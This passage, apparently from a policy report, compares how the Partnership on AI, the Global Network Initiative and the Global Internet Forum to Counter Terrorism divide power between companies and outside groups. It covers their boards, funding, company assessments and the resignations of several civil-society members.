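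A company can weaken or escape a recommendation at several of these stages. Its director can argue against a topic when the board sets the research plan, or vote against admitting a troublesome partner, since the board approves every application. In a working group, its experts can say a proposal is impractical, and outsiders may lack the information to contradict them. Objections at that stage are hard to trace. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) noted that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to the policy papers its staff wrote. Finally, a company can decline to adopt the finished guidance.

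Directors of the Partnership on AI are not supposed to decide what a project concludes. The Partnership presents this rule as a protection for findings that conflict with the founding companies' profits. The rule is sensible, but while it bars an Amazon director from blocking the condemnation of a technology, it also bars a civil-society director from insisting on one. Holding half the seats therefore gives the outside directors half the control over budgets, appointments and broad strategy, but much less control over the recommendations.

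The Partnership's February 2023 framework on synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered, sets out responsible practices for those who build the tools, create the content or distribute it. It went further than most of the Partnership's guidance because organisations that signed up as supporters had to provide a case study of how they applied it. The Partnership published 16 case studies in 2024, ten of them from companies, including Adobe, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. The first set covered transparency, consent and the line between harmful and responsible uses, and the second covered ways, such as labels, of telling an audience that AI had made or changed something. Google and two non-profits, Meedan and Code for Africa, completed the series in 2025.

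A company that signed therefore had to explain itself publicly, while the Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak framework has no such requirement. But the case studies are the supporters' own accounts, and no outside group votes on whether a company has complied, as one does at the Global Network Initiative. In the 2024 report, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI praised the framework as "beneficial towards collectively working out ways" to deal with global challenges, but did not name a product that OpenAI had changed because of it.

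Signing was also optional, so a company could help govern the Partnership without promising to follow its best-known guidance. Eighteen supporting organisations submitted case studies, at a time when the Partnership had well over 100 partners. Amazon, Apple and IBM all had directors on the board but are not among the eighteen. They may have had good reasons; IBM, for example, is not known for consumer media.

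### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international group that defends human rights online, joined about three years after the Partnership was founded. It already had doubts about voluntary ethics. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it called ethical principles only a first step and said it would press for "enforcement and accountability mechanisms".

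Access Now resigned on 13 October 2020, after about a year. In its letter to the Partnership's leadership, it complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society to play within PAI". It said it had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", or led them to consult civil society systematically. It acknowledged that it had learned from its peers there and contributed to the wider discussion.

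The letter also describes a policy disagreement. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. The Partnership had published an educational resource on facial recognition earlier in 2020 but took no position on whether anyone should use it. Access Now concluded that the members' views differed too radically for the Partnership ever to support a ban, and that it could achieve more by campaigning elsewhere.

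Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied through VentureBeat. She said changing industry practice takes a long time and the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She expected its work with companies to produce results over the following year, and pointed to Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake-detection contest that the Partnership oversaw. She also said its work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled those problems internally, but declined to name the companies. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership judged case by case where it could have the most impact, and would not always be best placed to take a stance.

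Lyons had a fair point about time, and a body with more than 100 members could hardly endorse every member's campaign. Access Now's demand for a ban was also a hard test, since many people who want strict rules on facial recognition would not ban it. Lyons's reply is weaker on company behaviour. A company gives up little by joining a contest to detect other people's deepfakes, and outsiders could not check the internal changes without knowing where they had taken place.

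The Partnership did take sides on other questions. It opposed using algorithms to assess the risk posed by people awaiting trial, and it called for special visas for AI researchers. Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, so the Partnership may have spoken up only where its funders had little to lose. Three examples cannot establish that, and the non-profit members may have disagreed among themselves. In June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft announced temporary halts to sales of facial recognition to the police, without any recommendation from the Partnership.

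### Whether equal seats give equal power

Critics of boards like the Partnership's argue that equal seats do not give equal power if one side supplies the money, the information and the staff time. All three concerns apply to the Partnership, but to different degrees.

Without the companies' money in 2024, the Partnership would have kept about $1.8 million of its income and faced a shortfall of some $6.6 million a year, enough to exhaust its reserves in little more than a year. Yet there is no public evidence that any company threatened to withdraw, and unrestricted grants at least prevent funders from picking projects. If foundations continue to provide almost half the revenue, dependence on the companies will be less of a concern.

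Access to information is harder to equalise. Only the companies know how they design their products and what they changed after reading a recommendation. An outsider on the board has no evident right to inspect this. The case studies help, but they mostly contain what companies are willing to disclose.

A large company can send a specialist to every working group, while a small charity may have one person for all of AI policy. The Partnership seems to have anticipated this, since its 2017 plans included a fellowship for people at non-profits. But its tax returns for 2023 and 2024 record no grants to anyone, so in those years it offered nothing like the monthly contract that paid for the Philadelphia residents' own planners. The Partnership's own employees make up for part of the difference in staff time by writing the drafts, so the non-profits do not have to write as much as the companies'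 staff. It had 28 employees in 2024 and spent $5.8 million on their pay and benefits.

The case studies are the best evidence of the Partnership on AI's influence, because the Partnership required them and anyone can read them. The Partnership also lists citations of its work in 2024 by several US government bodies, including the Department of Labor, the State Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. These citations show that officials found the material useful, but not that any company has changed a product. If officials turned the guidance into rules, it could eventually matter more to companies than a voluntary framework does.

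In 2025 the Partnership published a progress report on how developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products, document the models' effects after release. Checking whether companies follow guidance is more useful than publishing another set of principles. NIST cited this report too.

The critics are mostly right about the Partnership, but money may not be the main reason. Even if foundations paid for everything, the outside directors would still have no vote on the content of a recommendation, and the companies would still be free to ignore it. Equal seats probably do more to protect the organisation itself than to shape its recommendations, because the companies cannot easily replace its chief executive, close a programme or rewrite its bylaws if the outside directors all object. This benefit is hard to measure because failed attempts would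 probably have stayed private.

### Changes since 2024

On 25 March 2026 the Partnership on AI announced that Jatin Aythora, who runs research and development at the BBC, had become chair. Until then the chair had always come from a founding company, first Horvitz of Microsoft and then Jerremy Holland of Apple. The new vice-chairs are Nicol Turner Lee, founder of the AI Equity Lab, and Premkumar Natarajan of Capital One, who had earlier held Amazon's seat. Finlay remained chief executive. Holland's term has ended, so the companies may be one seat short unless the board has replaced him.

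In 2025 the Partnership also set up a standing group of outside advisers, the SAIGE Council. According to Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025*, these researchers are meant to keep its work independent and rigorous. The website now lists an Expert Council, which may be the same group under a new name. The advisers have no votes, and outsiders already have half the board. But directors are supposed to stay out of individual projects, so experts who comment on the research itself could affect a recommendation more than a director does.

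Membership has grown from 128 partners in 2024 to more than 150 by July 2026. The Partnership on AI announced eight more in October, all working on mental health and well-being. However, some of the best-known human-rights groups are no longer listed. VentureBeat named Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch as members in 2020, but neither the 2024 nor the 2025 annual report lists them as partners. They may have left in protest, run short of staff time or let their membership lapse. Some critics of the industry remain, including the ACLU, the free-expression group Article 19 and the AI Now Institute, a research group.

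The Partnership's newest project is a Progress Hub that will track what happens to the commitments made at international AI summits and will open to the public in spring 2027. It could give outsiders some of the follow-up that Access Now found lacking, but its announced purpose is to track summits and similar forums, not the partners' use of the Partnership's own guidance.

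## The Global Network Initiative: outside groups that vote on company assessments

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) lets outsiders vote on whether a company has kept its commitments, which neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the Partnership on AI does. Internet companies, human rights groups, academics and investors launched it in 2008 to govern how companies respond when a government demands censorship or data about users. This report includes GNI because it gives outsiders more formal power over companies than the AI bodies do, has assessed companies for more than a decade, and now works on government interventions in AI.

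The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, helped negotiate GNI's founding terms. As EFF (2013) recalled, trust between internet companies and human rights groups had reached its lowest point by 2006. Yahoo had given the Chinese government data about a journalist, Shi Tao, which led to his conviction, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. GNI launched in October 2008 after two years of negotiations, according to GNI (2024). Companies that join commit to principles on free expression and privacy. For example, they should ask officials to put a demand in writing, interpret it narrowly, and challenge it in court where appropriate.

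### Who holds the seats and who pays

GNI's *Governance Charter*, last revised in April 2024, gives the board up to 13 votes. Companies hold six, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) three, academics two, investors one and an independent chair one. GNI's *Board of Directors* page gives figures about twice as large, apparently because it counts the alternates who stand in for absent directors.

Each of the four groups, which GNI calls constituencies, selects its own directors after consulting the others, so companies cannot choose which critics join the board. At the Partnership on AI, by contrast, the board appears to fill its own vacancies. Two African digital-rights groups, CIPESA and Paradigm Initiative, and the Software Freedom Law Center in India currently hold GNI's NGO seats. GNI's chair needs a majority in every constituency as well as a majority of all participants, and the vice-chair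 cannot come from a company.

Companies pay annual fees that rise with their revenue. A company may first spend a year as an observer, when it pays 30% of its full fee and does not take part in the assessments. GNI does not list the amounts on its joining page, so outsiders cannot work out how much it depends on its largest members. NGOs, investors and academic institutions pay nominal dues, and individual academics can contribute work instead. GNI also seeks grants from foundations and governments.

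Companies can't vote on their own to cut their fees, because changing their funding commitments requires support from every constituency, but they can leave and stop paying. GNI would also lose a company's dues if it expelled that company, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Ring-fenced funding would remove that reason. In 2024 GNI also tried out a new source of income by arranging contact between companies and human rights organisations. One project helped a company deal with conditions in Myanmar. If GNI earns money this way from companies it also assesses, it will have another reason to stay on good terms with them.

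GNI spends some of its budget on helping outside groups take part. In 2024 it helped 37 members travel to its meetings and participate in them, through funding or other support. It also began a trial of financial support for members from poorer regions who do work for GNI. This kind of help can get a small NGO from Dhaka or Dar es Salaam to a meeting, though the NGO still has far fewer staff to spare than Google.

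### How an assessment works

GNI (2024) describes the procedure in its assessment toolkit:

1. After one year of membership, a company reports to the board on its own policies. The board discusses this self-assessment but does not vote on it.
2. Every two to three years, the company undergoes an independent assessment. It picks an assessor from a pool that GNI has accredited, negotiates the price and pays.
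3. The company and the assessor agree on a set of cases, typically eight. GNI suggests that at least four should concern specific government demands, two on free expression and two on privacy. Members from outside the companies propose cases too.
4. The assessor examines the company's policies and checks, through documents and interviews, how staff handled the cases. The company may write the first draft of most answers, which the assessor then verifies.
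5. The company reviews the report twice before GNI's members see it, and may correct errors and take out confidential material. The assessor must state whether it had enough information to do the job.
6. A task force of GNI members reads the report on a secure website, where they cannot download or print it. Three weeks later they spend at least an hour questioning the company and its assessor, and then take a first vote.
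7. The board makes the final decision. It has to determine whether the company is making good-faith efforts to put the principles into practice, "with improvement over time".

The task force is new, and in the first four rounds only the board saw the reports and voted. Aung (2025), in *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*, explained that the board represented a shrinking share of GNI's members as their number grew from 22 at the start to more than 100 now. Any member can now join the committee that supplies the task force's members, after completing training and promising confidentiality.

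Companies have plenty of influence over this process. An assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be tactful, and a company that drafts its own answers gives the first account of what happened. The third step is the best protection against this, because human rights groups often know which government demands caused harm. If a company refuses to have a case examined, the assessor must name the case in the report and explain why it was left out. A company that rejects one of the task force's recommendations must also explain why. Only GNI's members can read these explanations, but the Frontier Model Forum does not give reasoned responses of this kind.

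Since 2024, companies have also been able to bring a difficult case to the committee before their assessment. Outsiders can then advise the company while it is still handling the problem, which may help users more than a verdict two years later.

### Who can block a finding

A finding on a company needs a supermajority, meaning votes in favour from two-thirds of the full board and at least half of each constituency. On a board of 13, the first condition requires nine votes, so five members can block a finding. The second condition allows far fewer members to block one.

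| Group | Votes | Needed in favour | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| NGOs | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Academics | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Investors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole board | 13 | 9 | 5 |

Two NGOs can deny Google or Microsoft a favourable finding, even if everyone else on the board is satisfied. The single investor, currently Nick Pelosi of the fund manager Federated Hermes, can do the same. The task force has the same mix of votes but no chair, so it needs eight of 12 votes, and the same number of members from each constituency can block a decision.

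Outsiders can withhold approval from a company, but they cannot reach an unfavourable finding unless some of the other companies agree. An unfavourable finding also takes a supermajority of nine votes, including at least half of the companies, as does placing a company under special review or expelling it. Outsiders hold only seven votes, including the chair's. A company cannot vote on its own assessment, so if it has a seat on the board, five companies remain, and three of them can block an unfavourable finding.

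It is unclear what happens if neither side gets its supermajority. The task force's voting form has a box for each outcome but counts only the votes for a favourable one, so a failed vote might mean an unfavourable finding or no finding. The charter's glossary defines compliance as a finding by "independent members of the Board", which would seem to exclude the companies, but the form gives them six votes.

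If an assessment uncovers a serious problem, the company must write a plan to correct it and report on its progress. The board can then place the company under special review for 120 days, extend that review, and eventually expel the company.

The outside groups that vote on company assessments, like all GNI members, may not reveal confidential information or even the existence of a confidential discussion, and they can lose their membership if they do. A task force member who disagrees with a finding may attach a signed statement, which goes to the board but not to the public. GNI publishes the board's determination on each company, but the company can keep any non-public information out of it. The company makes its own statement within about six months, in any format it chooses, though GNI asks companies to avoid words like "compliance" and "pass".

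### What the assessments have found

No company failed in any of the first four rounds.

| Round | Companies assessed | Cases | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | Google, Microsoft, Yahoo | – | All compliant |
| 2015/16 | Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Yahoo | 59 | All compliant |
| 2018/19 | All companies then due | – | All making good-faith efforts |
| 2021/22 | 11 companies | 88 | All making good-faith efforts |

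In *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*, Access Now, which later quit the Partnership on AI, called GNI's efforts "sector-leading". Judging by the published details, the fourth round was the most thorough. GNI (2023) reported that assessors had conducted 114 interviews, about ten per company, and reviewed thousands of pages of documents. By then the companies included telecoms operators such as Orange and Vodafone and the equipment makers Nokia and Ericsson.

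GNI staggered the fifth round of assessments, with three companies in the second half of 2024 and the rest due in two groups in 2025. GNI reports the outcomes in its annual reports, and released the one for 2025 on 4 November 2026, according to its *News & Media Releases*.

A perfect record has several possible explanations. Membership is voluntary, so companies with poor policies may never apply. Assessors may find faults early enough for companies to correct them before the vote, and a favourable finding can come with recommendations. Or the standard may be so low that almost any company would pass. More than one of these may be true, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributes because the reports are confidential. Whatever the explanation, Vodafone and Orange both received the same finding of good-faith efforts, so it doesn't help a customer judge which company resists governments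 more firmly.

The assessment process may matter more than the verdict. During an assessment, people from human rights groups read about how a company dealt with a government, ask questions about it, and make recommendations that the next assessor must follow up. GNI described the assessments in 2018/19 as a way to give its outside directors insight into the companies. This is an advantage over the Partnership on AI. Whether it is enough depends on how much the companies can disclose, and one of GNI's founding members left over this issue.

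### The Electronic Frontier Foundation leaves in 2013

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described programmes that collected users' communications from companies including Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook. The companies often could not discuss the orders they received, or even admit receiving any.

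EFF resigned from GNI on 10 October 2013. In the resignation letter, EFF directors Danny O'Brien and Jillian York wrote that EFF could no longer put its name to joint statements that relied on shared knowledge of how secure the companies' products were. They doubted that any audit, "no matter how independent", would uncover weaknesses that a government had secretly imposed. In its press release, EFF added that it could no longer stand behind the credibility of the assessments, which it considered one of GNI's most significant achievements. GNI had not yet finished its first round of assessments.

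The companies had not necessarily done anything wrong in their dealings with GNI, and EFF acknowledged that many people in the industry disliked the surveillance. More seats for NGOs would not have helped, because their directors would still have voted without seeing the evidence. GNI now requires assessors to report any gaps in what they were shown, but this works only if the company can admit that something is missing, which a secret order may forbid.

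GNI replied by email that it appreciated EFF's contributions and looked forward to working with EFF as an outside organization, according to Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative*. It said it had just admitted six new members and observers, and argued that government secrecy made its work more important than ever. The month before, it had asked 21 governments, including the United States and Britain, to report on their surveillance requests and let companies disclose them. This was a sensible request, but GNI did not explain in its reply how anyone could trust an assessment in the meantime. Joe McNamee, who headed an association of European digital-rights groups, told Computerworld that the association had always doubted GNI's value and that none of its members had supported joining when they discussed it in 2010.

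EFF's letter also contains some of the best evidence that GNI changed how companies behave, because a departing member had little reason to flatter it. EFF gave initiatives like GNI much of the credit for companies' greater awareness of censorship and surveillance. It noted that many large companies had begun to publish reports on government demands and that GNI's members were speeding up human rights cases on their own services, all without regulation.

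### The NYU Stern Center leaves in 2016

The Center for Business and Human Rights at New York University's Stern School of Business left over GNI's own decisions. Its leaders, Michael Posner and Sarah Labowitz, had taken part in the founding negotiations. In December 2015 GNI's board agreed on terms for admitting a group of telecoms companies, and seven of them accepted. Those seven would be observers in 2016 and could become full members in March 2017. Posner and Labowitz wrote their resignation letter on 29 January 2016.

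Their main complaint was about the standard used to assess companies. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* (2016), the board had voted in spring 2015 to remove the word "compliance" from GNI's principles and guidelines to attract the telecoms companies. It would instead assess whether a company had committed to the principles and was making good-faith efforts to apply them. "This is not a meaningful standard," Posner and Labowitz wrote. They assumed that every member was acting in good faith and wanted to know whether each one followed the rules.

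The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also thought GNI had too little money for its task. GNI's annual budget was under $1 million, which had to cover policy work, training and the assessments. The telecoms companies were to join at what the centre called a deeply discounted rate compared with the founders' contributions, and nobody had settled what they would pay later. In *Why We’re Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016), the centre proposed admitting them as observers for a year without fixing the terms of full membership. GNI could have used that year to decide its purpose and how to fund it.

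GNI appears not to have answered the letter in public. GNI (2015) reported that the board had already reviewed its strategy in 2014, and GNI went ahead with the expansion. In July 2016, when the second round of results came out, GNI (2016) still called the five companies compliant, but explained that this meant they were making good-faith efforts and improving. GNI had kept the word after the vote, but in the weaker sense that the centre objected to. Human Rights in China, another founding member, resigned the same month. HRIC (2016) stressed the need for "meaningful compliance" and rigorous accountability.

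The centre's criticism of the standard has held up well, since no published assessment has yet found that a company failed the good-faith test. But a stricter test might have kept many telecoms operators out, because they need government licences and have staff in the countries that make the demands, and so may have little room to refuse. GNI could then have held three or five internet companies to a clear rule while having no view into the networks that governments order to shut down. By 2022 it was assessing 11 companies, and outside groups were reading confidential reports on all of them. GNI covered more companies by giving up some rigour, and reasonable people can disagree about whether that was worth it.

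### GNI's view of outside groups in AI

GNI began documenting government interventions in AI in 2024. In November 2025, GNI and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi launched MAP-AI, a project on participation in AI governance, according to GNI's *Collaborations*. The centre's Jhalak Kakkar holds one of the academic seats on GNI's board.

In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (2026), GNI's executive director, Jason Pielemeier, set out a view of outsiders' role by comparing who had signed four open letters from 2026 and what the signatories wanted.

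| Letter | Date | Signatories | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies | US government help to buy time for safety and oversight |
| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* | September | More than 200 academics, evaluators and civil-society representatives | Conditions for credible outside evaluation |
| *Trust Needs Evidence* | October | 141 people from research, civil society, companies and government | Principles for independent evaluation |
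| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* | October | 84 academics, civil-society groups and technical experts, mostly from outside the West | Human rights, inequality and broad participation |

All four letters treat independent oversight as essential, but they imply different jobs for outsiders. The September letter and *Trust Needs Evidence* focus on people who test AI systems. The fourth letter, from MAP-AI, says outside groups should also help write the standards, on the grounds that assessments work better if companies, civil society, academics and technical experts develop the framework together, an arrangement close to GNI's.

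Few people signed more than one letter. Pielemeier took this as a sign that the groups calling for oversight are badly coordinated, and saw an opportunity for them to build partnerships. That conclusion is unsurprising from the head of GNI, which exists to bring such groups together, and Pielemeier disclosed GNI's part in one of the letters. Still, companies can more easily put off four groups with separate demands than one group with a shared list. EFF's experience suggests addressing the September letter's narrower concern first, because a jointly written standard is of little use if assessors cannot see whether a company meets it.

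Google, Meta and Microsoft have seats on GNI's board and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. For years they have let human rights groups vote on assessments of how they handle government demands. They have not offered anyone outside the industry a similar vote on the safety of their AI models, which GNI's assessments do not cover.

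## The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism: a company board with an outside advisory committee

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) has an operating board of companies and an advisory board of outsiders, called the Independent Advisory Committee. The Frontier Model Forum announced the same structure in 2023. GIFCT's committee cannot vote on anything the companies do, so it has much less formal power than the outside groups at GNI. But it has written rules, a paid chair and two published annual reports that describe how the operating board treated its advice.

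Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube formed GIFCT on 26 June 2017 to coordinate their work against terrorist material on their services, according to GIFCT's *About Our Leadership*. It began as a shared project with no separate organisation. In March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. That September the founders announced that GIFCT would become an independent non-profit. Nicholas Rasmussen, a former head of the US National Counterterrorism Center, became its first executive director in 2020, and the advisory committee began work at about that time. GIFCT had 24 member companies by mid-2023 and 44 by November 2026.

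### The shared database

GIFCT's main tool is a database of hashes. A hash is a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. When one company finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash to the database, and other members can check whether anyone has uploaded the same video to their services. The companies don't share the video itself, and each decides whether to remove a match.

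*The terrorism database big platforms rely on* (Kramer, 2022) explained the need for such cooperation after a white supremacist killed ten people in Buffalo, New York. Twitch, a live-video service, cut off the suspect's broadcast within two minutes, but removing a video from one service does little to stop copies from appearing on others.

A shared database can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly adds a news report or a recording of a war crime, several others may take it down, and the person who posted it may never learn why. Outsiders cannot find such errors from the hashes, because a hash does not reveal what was in the video. They would need to see the original material or rely on someone who had.

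### Board seats and money

The founders have permanent seats on the operating board. Meta (formerly Facebook), Microsoft and YouTube still hold theirs, but the fourth founder, Twitter (now X), had left the board by March 2025. According to GIFCT's *Governance* page, the other members elect up to two more companies each year. In December 2025, GIFCT (2025) announced the election of Discord and Twitch for 2026.

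The founders may soon lose their majority on the board. They hold three of the five votes, so if the board decides by simple majority, they can pass any motion without the elected companies. GIFCT (2026) reported in November that it was opening another elected seat. With six members, a motion would need four votes, so the founders could still block any motion but would need at least one ally to pass one. The change would give smaller companies more power, but outsiders would still have no vote.

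Member companies fund GIFCT's operations through contributions that vary by tier. The founders have contributed since the start and other members since 2021 (GIFCT, 2022). The other members contributed for about four years before any of them sat on the board. The founders, who have funded GIFCT the longest, hold permanent, unelected seats.

In 2023 the committee said the demands on GIFCT did not match its staff and funding. It was unsure, however, whether GIFCT should seek money from outside its membership. Outside money would make GIFCT less dependent on the companies, but government money would increase the influence of officials who already advise GIFCT through the committee.

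The companies also control the advisory committee's funding through the operating board, which approves GIFCT's annual budget. That budget includes the committee's secretariat. The secretariat's staff are GIFCT employees, and the committee's chair helps manage them. GIFCT pays the chair as a contractor. The other members are volunteers, though non-government members can ask GIFCT to cover the costs of taking part.

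### How the committee works

The committee largely chooses its own members. It must advertise a vacancy within two weeks of hearing that a member plans to leave. GIFCT's open call, *Membership, Independent Advisory Committee* (2025), sought people with expertise in areas such as terrorism, human rights and content moderation, and preferred applicants from communities affected by terrorism or the response to it. Under terms of reference that GIFCT (2026) issued in January, the committee's chair tells the board whom the committee wants to appoint, and the board's chair "will communicate its endorsement". That wording leaves little room for a veto, although according to GIFCT's governance page, the board is responsible for reviewing and updating the committee's composition.

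The advisory committee's members elect its chair by majority vote, and the operating board then endorses the choice. The chair cannot represent a government or a member company, and attends operating board meetings without a vote. Ghayda Hassan, a founding member of the committee, chaired it for three years until June 2025. Her successor, Jonathan Russell of the Violence Prevention Network, was previously vice-chair and had earlier worked on terrorism prevention in Meta's Safety Policy team (GIFCT, 2025). Russell probably understands better than most outsiders how a platform makes decisions. His appointment also shows how small the field is, since Meta, his former employer, chaired the operating board in 2026.

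The committee started under interim terms, which GIFCT (2021) published. The current terms differ in several ways.

| Subject | Interim terms, 2021 | Terms of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental members | At least 12 | 12 to 15, and at least 60% of the committee |
| Governments | Seven named, one of them unconfirmed | Six to eight |
| International bodies | Two | Two to three |
| Academics | No limit | No more than the other civil-society members |
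| Decisions | Consensus, with a vote in exceptional cases | Majority vote, with dissenting views recorded |
| Access to information | No specific right | Summaries of board minutes, and relevant board papers before meetings |
| Reply to advice | No duty | A formal response to the annual report and to other recommendations |
| Membership criteria | The committee evaluates them | The committee advises on them |

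The duty to reply is the most valuable addition. In her foreword to GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025), Hassan wrote that the board and GIFCT's staff may ignore the committee's advice if they tell the committee why. This comes close to a reasoned response, but the board owes the explanation to the committee and does not have to publish it. GIFCT's website links to the committee's reports for 2023 and 2024 and to one response from the board.

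Other changes weakened the committee. The 2025 open call made it responsible for evaluating "GIFCT members' adherence" to their commitments, but the terms issued three months later omit this task. The committee still assesses GIFCT's own progress each year. It must also still ensure that GIFCT's work complies with human rights law, but now "in coordination with GIFCT and relevant legal advisors". Legal advice may improve the committee's work, but the change also gives GIFCT a role in reviewing its own compliance.

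Committee members have to be careful how they disagree with GIFCT. The board cannot expel them on its own, which gives them some protection, but the committee may expel a member by a two-thirds vote. The grounds include damage to GIFCT's "reputation and goodwill". A human rights group that publicly accused GIFCT of removing lawful speech would surely cause such damage, even if the accusation were correct.

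### Governments among the outsiders

On 30 July 2020 a coalition of human rights and digital-rights groups, including Human Rights Watch and the Center for Democracy & Technology, published an open letter to Rasmussen. They objected to governments being on the new committee and to the lack of outside access to the database.

The objection to governments advising GIFCT is that advice involves no order to challenge in court. Normally, an official who wants a company to delete a lawful video may have no legal power to demand it, and where that power exists, the company or the user may be able to contest the order. Google, Meta and Microsoft have promised at GNI to resist excessive government demands, but at GIFCT the same companies (YouTube belongs to Google) take advice from governments on how to deal with terrorist content.

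GIFCT has some safeguards against this. Governments cannot hold a majority of the committee's seats, and those on the committee must belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that have pledged to support human rights online. This requirement keeps out many of the worst censors. The committee influences the database's priorities and scope but does not choose which videos go into it. In March 2025, for example, it suggested that GIFCT reconsider whether the database should extend further beyond groups on the United Nations' terrorism lists. Those lists consist mostly of Islamist groups, so a wider database might treat different kinds of extremism more evenly, but it would also lead companies to remove more material.

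Governments are worth consulting about terrorism because they investigate attacks and may know which groups are moving to new services. But the officials on the committee come mainly from ministries responsible for public safety, home affairs or justice, as is the case for Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. The European Union sends its department for migration and home affairs. A government might also have a privacy regulator or a human rights ambassador, who would probably give different advice.

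Government members also find it easier to do the committee's work. GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report* (2023) described them as active contributors to the committee's reports, while some civil-society members contributed less because they were short of time and staff. It added that slow replies from the board tended to discourage civil-society members. A committee with a civil-society majority could therefore produce advice that officials had largely shaped.

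Under the 2026 terms, governments and international bodies cannot fill all 11 of the seats open to them. Filling them would require 17 non-governmental members under the 60% rule, but the maximum is 15, which leaves room for only ten public bodies. In March 2025, the committee had ten civil-society members, eight governments and two international bodies, so civil society held half the seats.

### The human rights assessment of 2021

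GIFCT commissioned the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) to assess its effects on human rights. BSR published the assessment in July 2021. Its recommendations included adopting a human rights policy and reaching a common understanding of what counts as terrorist and violent extremist content. Rasmussen responded the same month with a plan for carrying out the recommendations.

GIFCT acted on both. It had a human rights policy by December 2022 and has since published a guide to definitions. Its *About* page links to the assessment, Rasmussen's plan and the policy, so anyone can compare them. In 2023 the committee praised GIFCT's "rigorous work" on assessing members' commitment to human rights, but also wanted it to examine how well those companies were dealing with terrorist content. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024* reported continued progress on the assessment's recommendations,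 which suggests some were still unfinished three years later. In 2025 GIFCT expanded its contacts with UN human rights officials and gave its members guidance on human rights, according to its *Our Impact in 2025*.

The main governance changes since the assessment are the elected board seats and the committee's rights to information and replies. These changes cannot be credited to BSR alone, because in 2023 the committee asked for a smaller platform on the board and for written replies explaining which advice the board had rejected and why.

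GIFCT has kept the features that the 2020 letter criticised. Governments still sit on the committee, and the 2026 terms give its members no right to inspect the database. A GIFCT working group produced guidance in 2024 on how the database should develop, so outsiders can influence its general design, but this does not let them check whether a particular hash belongs there.

### Whether the committee's advice has changed anything

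The clearest test of the committee's influence came in 2022 and 2023, when GIFCT's board chose a new executive director without consulting the committee, which had repeatedly asked for a say. Outsiders could have offered useful advice on this decision at little risk to security. The committee also complained that the board left it out of decisions about which companies to admit. GIFCT did consult the committee about its annual summits in 2022 and 2023, but the committee said GIFCT did not use the advice to make them more productive for the different groups who attended.

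The committee was partly responsible for its own difficulties. It delivered some advice late and spent much of the year on its internal rules. Some members left, and it removed others who did not attend meetings. It acknowledged that GIFCT's staff replied quickly to its advice, but complained that it often could not tell what the board did next.

Advice on GIFCT's working groups had more effect. The committee submitted a report on them in 2022, received a formal response, and noted over the following months that GIFCT had carried out several of its recommendations. GIFCT also supported most of the proposals in the committee's report on expanding the membership. Six companies joined between August 2022 and June 2023, but few were the smaller, riskier and non-Western platforms that the committee wanted. Seven more joined in 2024, many of them subsidiaries. The committee accepted that many higher-risk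 platforms may not want to join, so the board was not solely to blame.

The best evidence that the advisory committee influenced the board concerns the elected seats. In 2023 the committee asked the board to give a smaller platform a seat by mid-2024, and it separately urged GIFCT to recruit more gaming services. The board revised its bylaws in 2024, and Discord and Twitch, both popular with gamers, took their seats for 2026, about 18 months after the committee's deadline. Neither company is small, however, and Amazon owns Twitch. The bylaws had also already called for more members in 2023, so the committee was pressing the board to follow its own rules.

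In the same report, the committee warned that some member platforms were failing to meet their basic commitment to deal with terrorist and violent extremist content, and that some companies had cut their safety teams. It wanted GIFCT to hold the companies on the board to the same standards as everyone else. It did not name any companies, which may have kept the discussion civil but left the public unable to judge whether GIFCT acted on the warning.

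The committee issued 31 recommendations for 2024, and GIFCT made progress on many of them. For 2025 the committee instead adopted three priorities that followed GIFCT's own strategic plan. It planned to give quarterly briefings on new threats and to help ensure "the best value for GIFCT member companies". Companies are probably more likely to act on three priorities than on 31 recommendations, and the committee insisted that it would remain independent. But advisers who take their priorities from the organisation's plan are less likely to question that plan. The 2025 priorities do not address a question the committee raised in 2023, which was whether GIFCT was a body "by tech for tech" or a multistakeholder forum. The committee had argued that if GIFCT was a multistakeholder forum, people from outside the industry should join its operating board.

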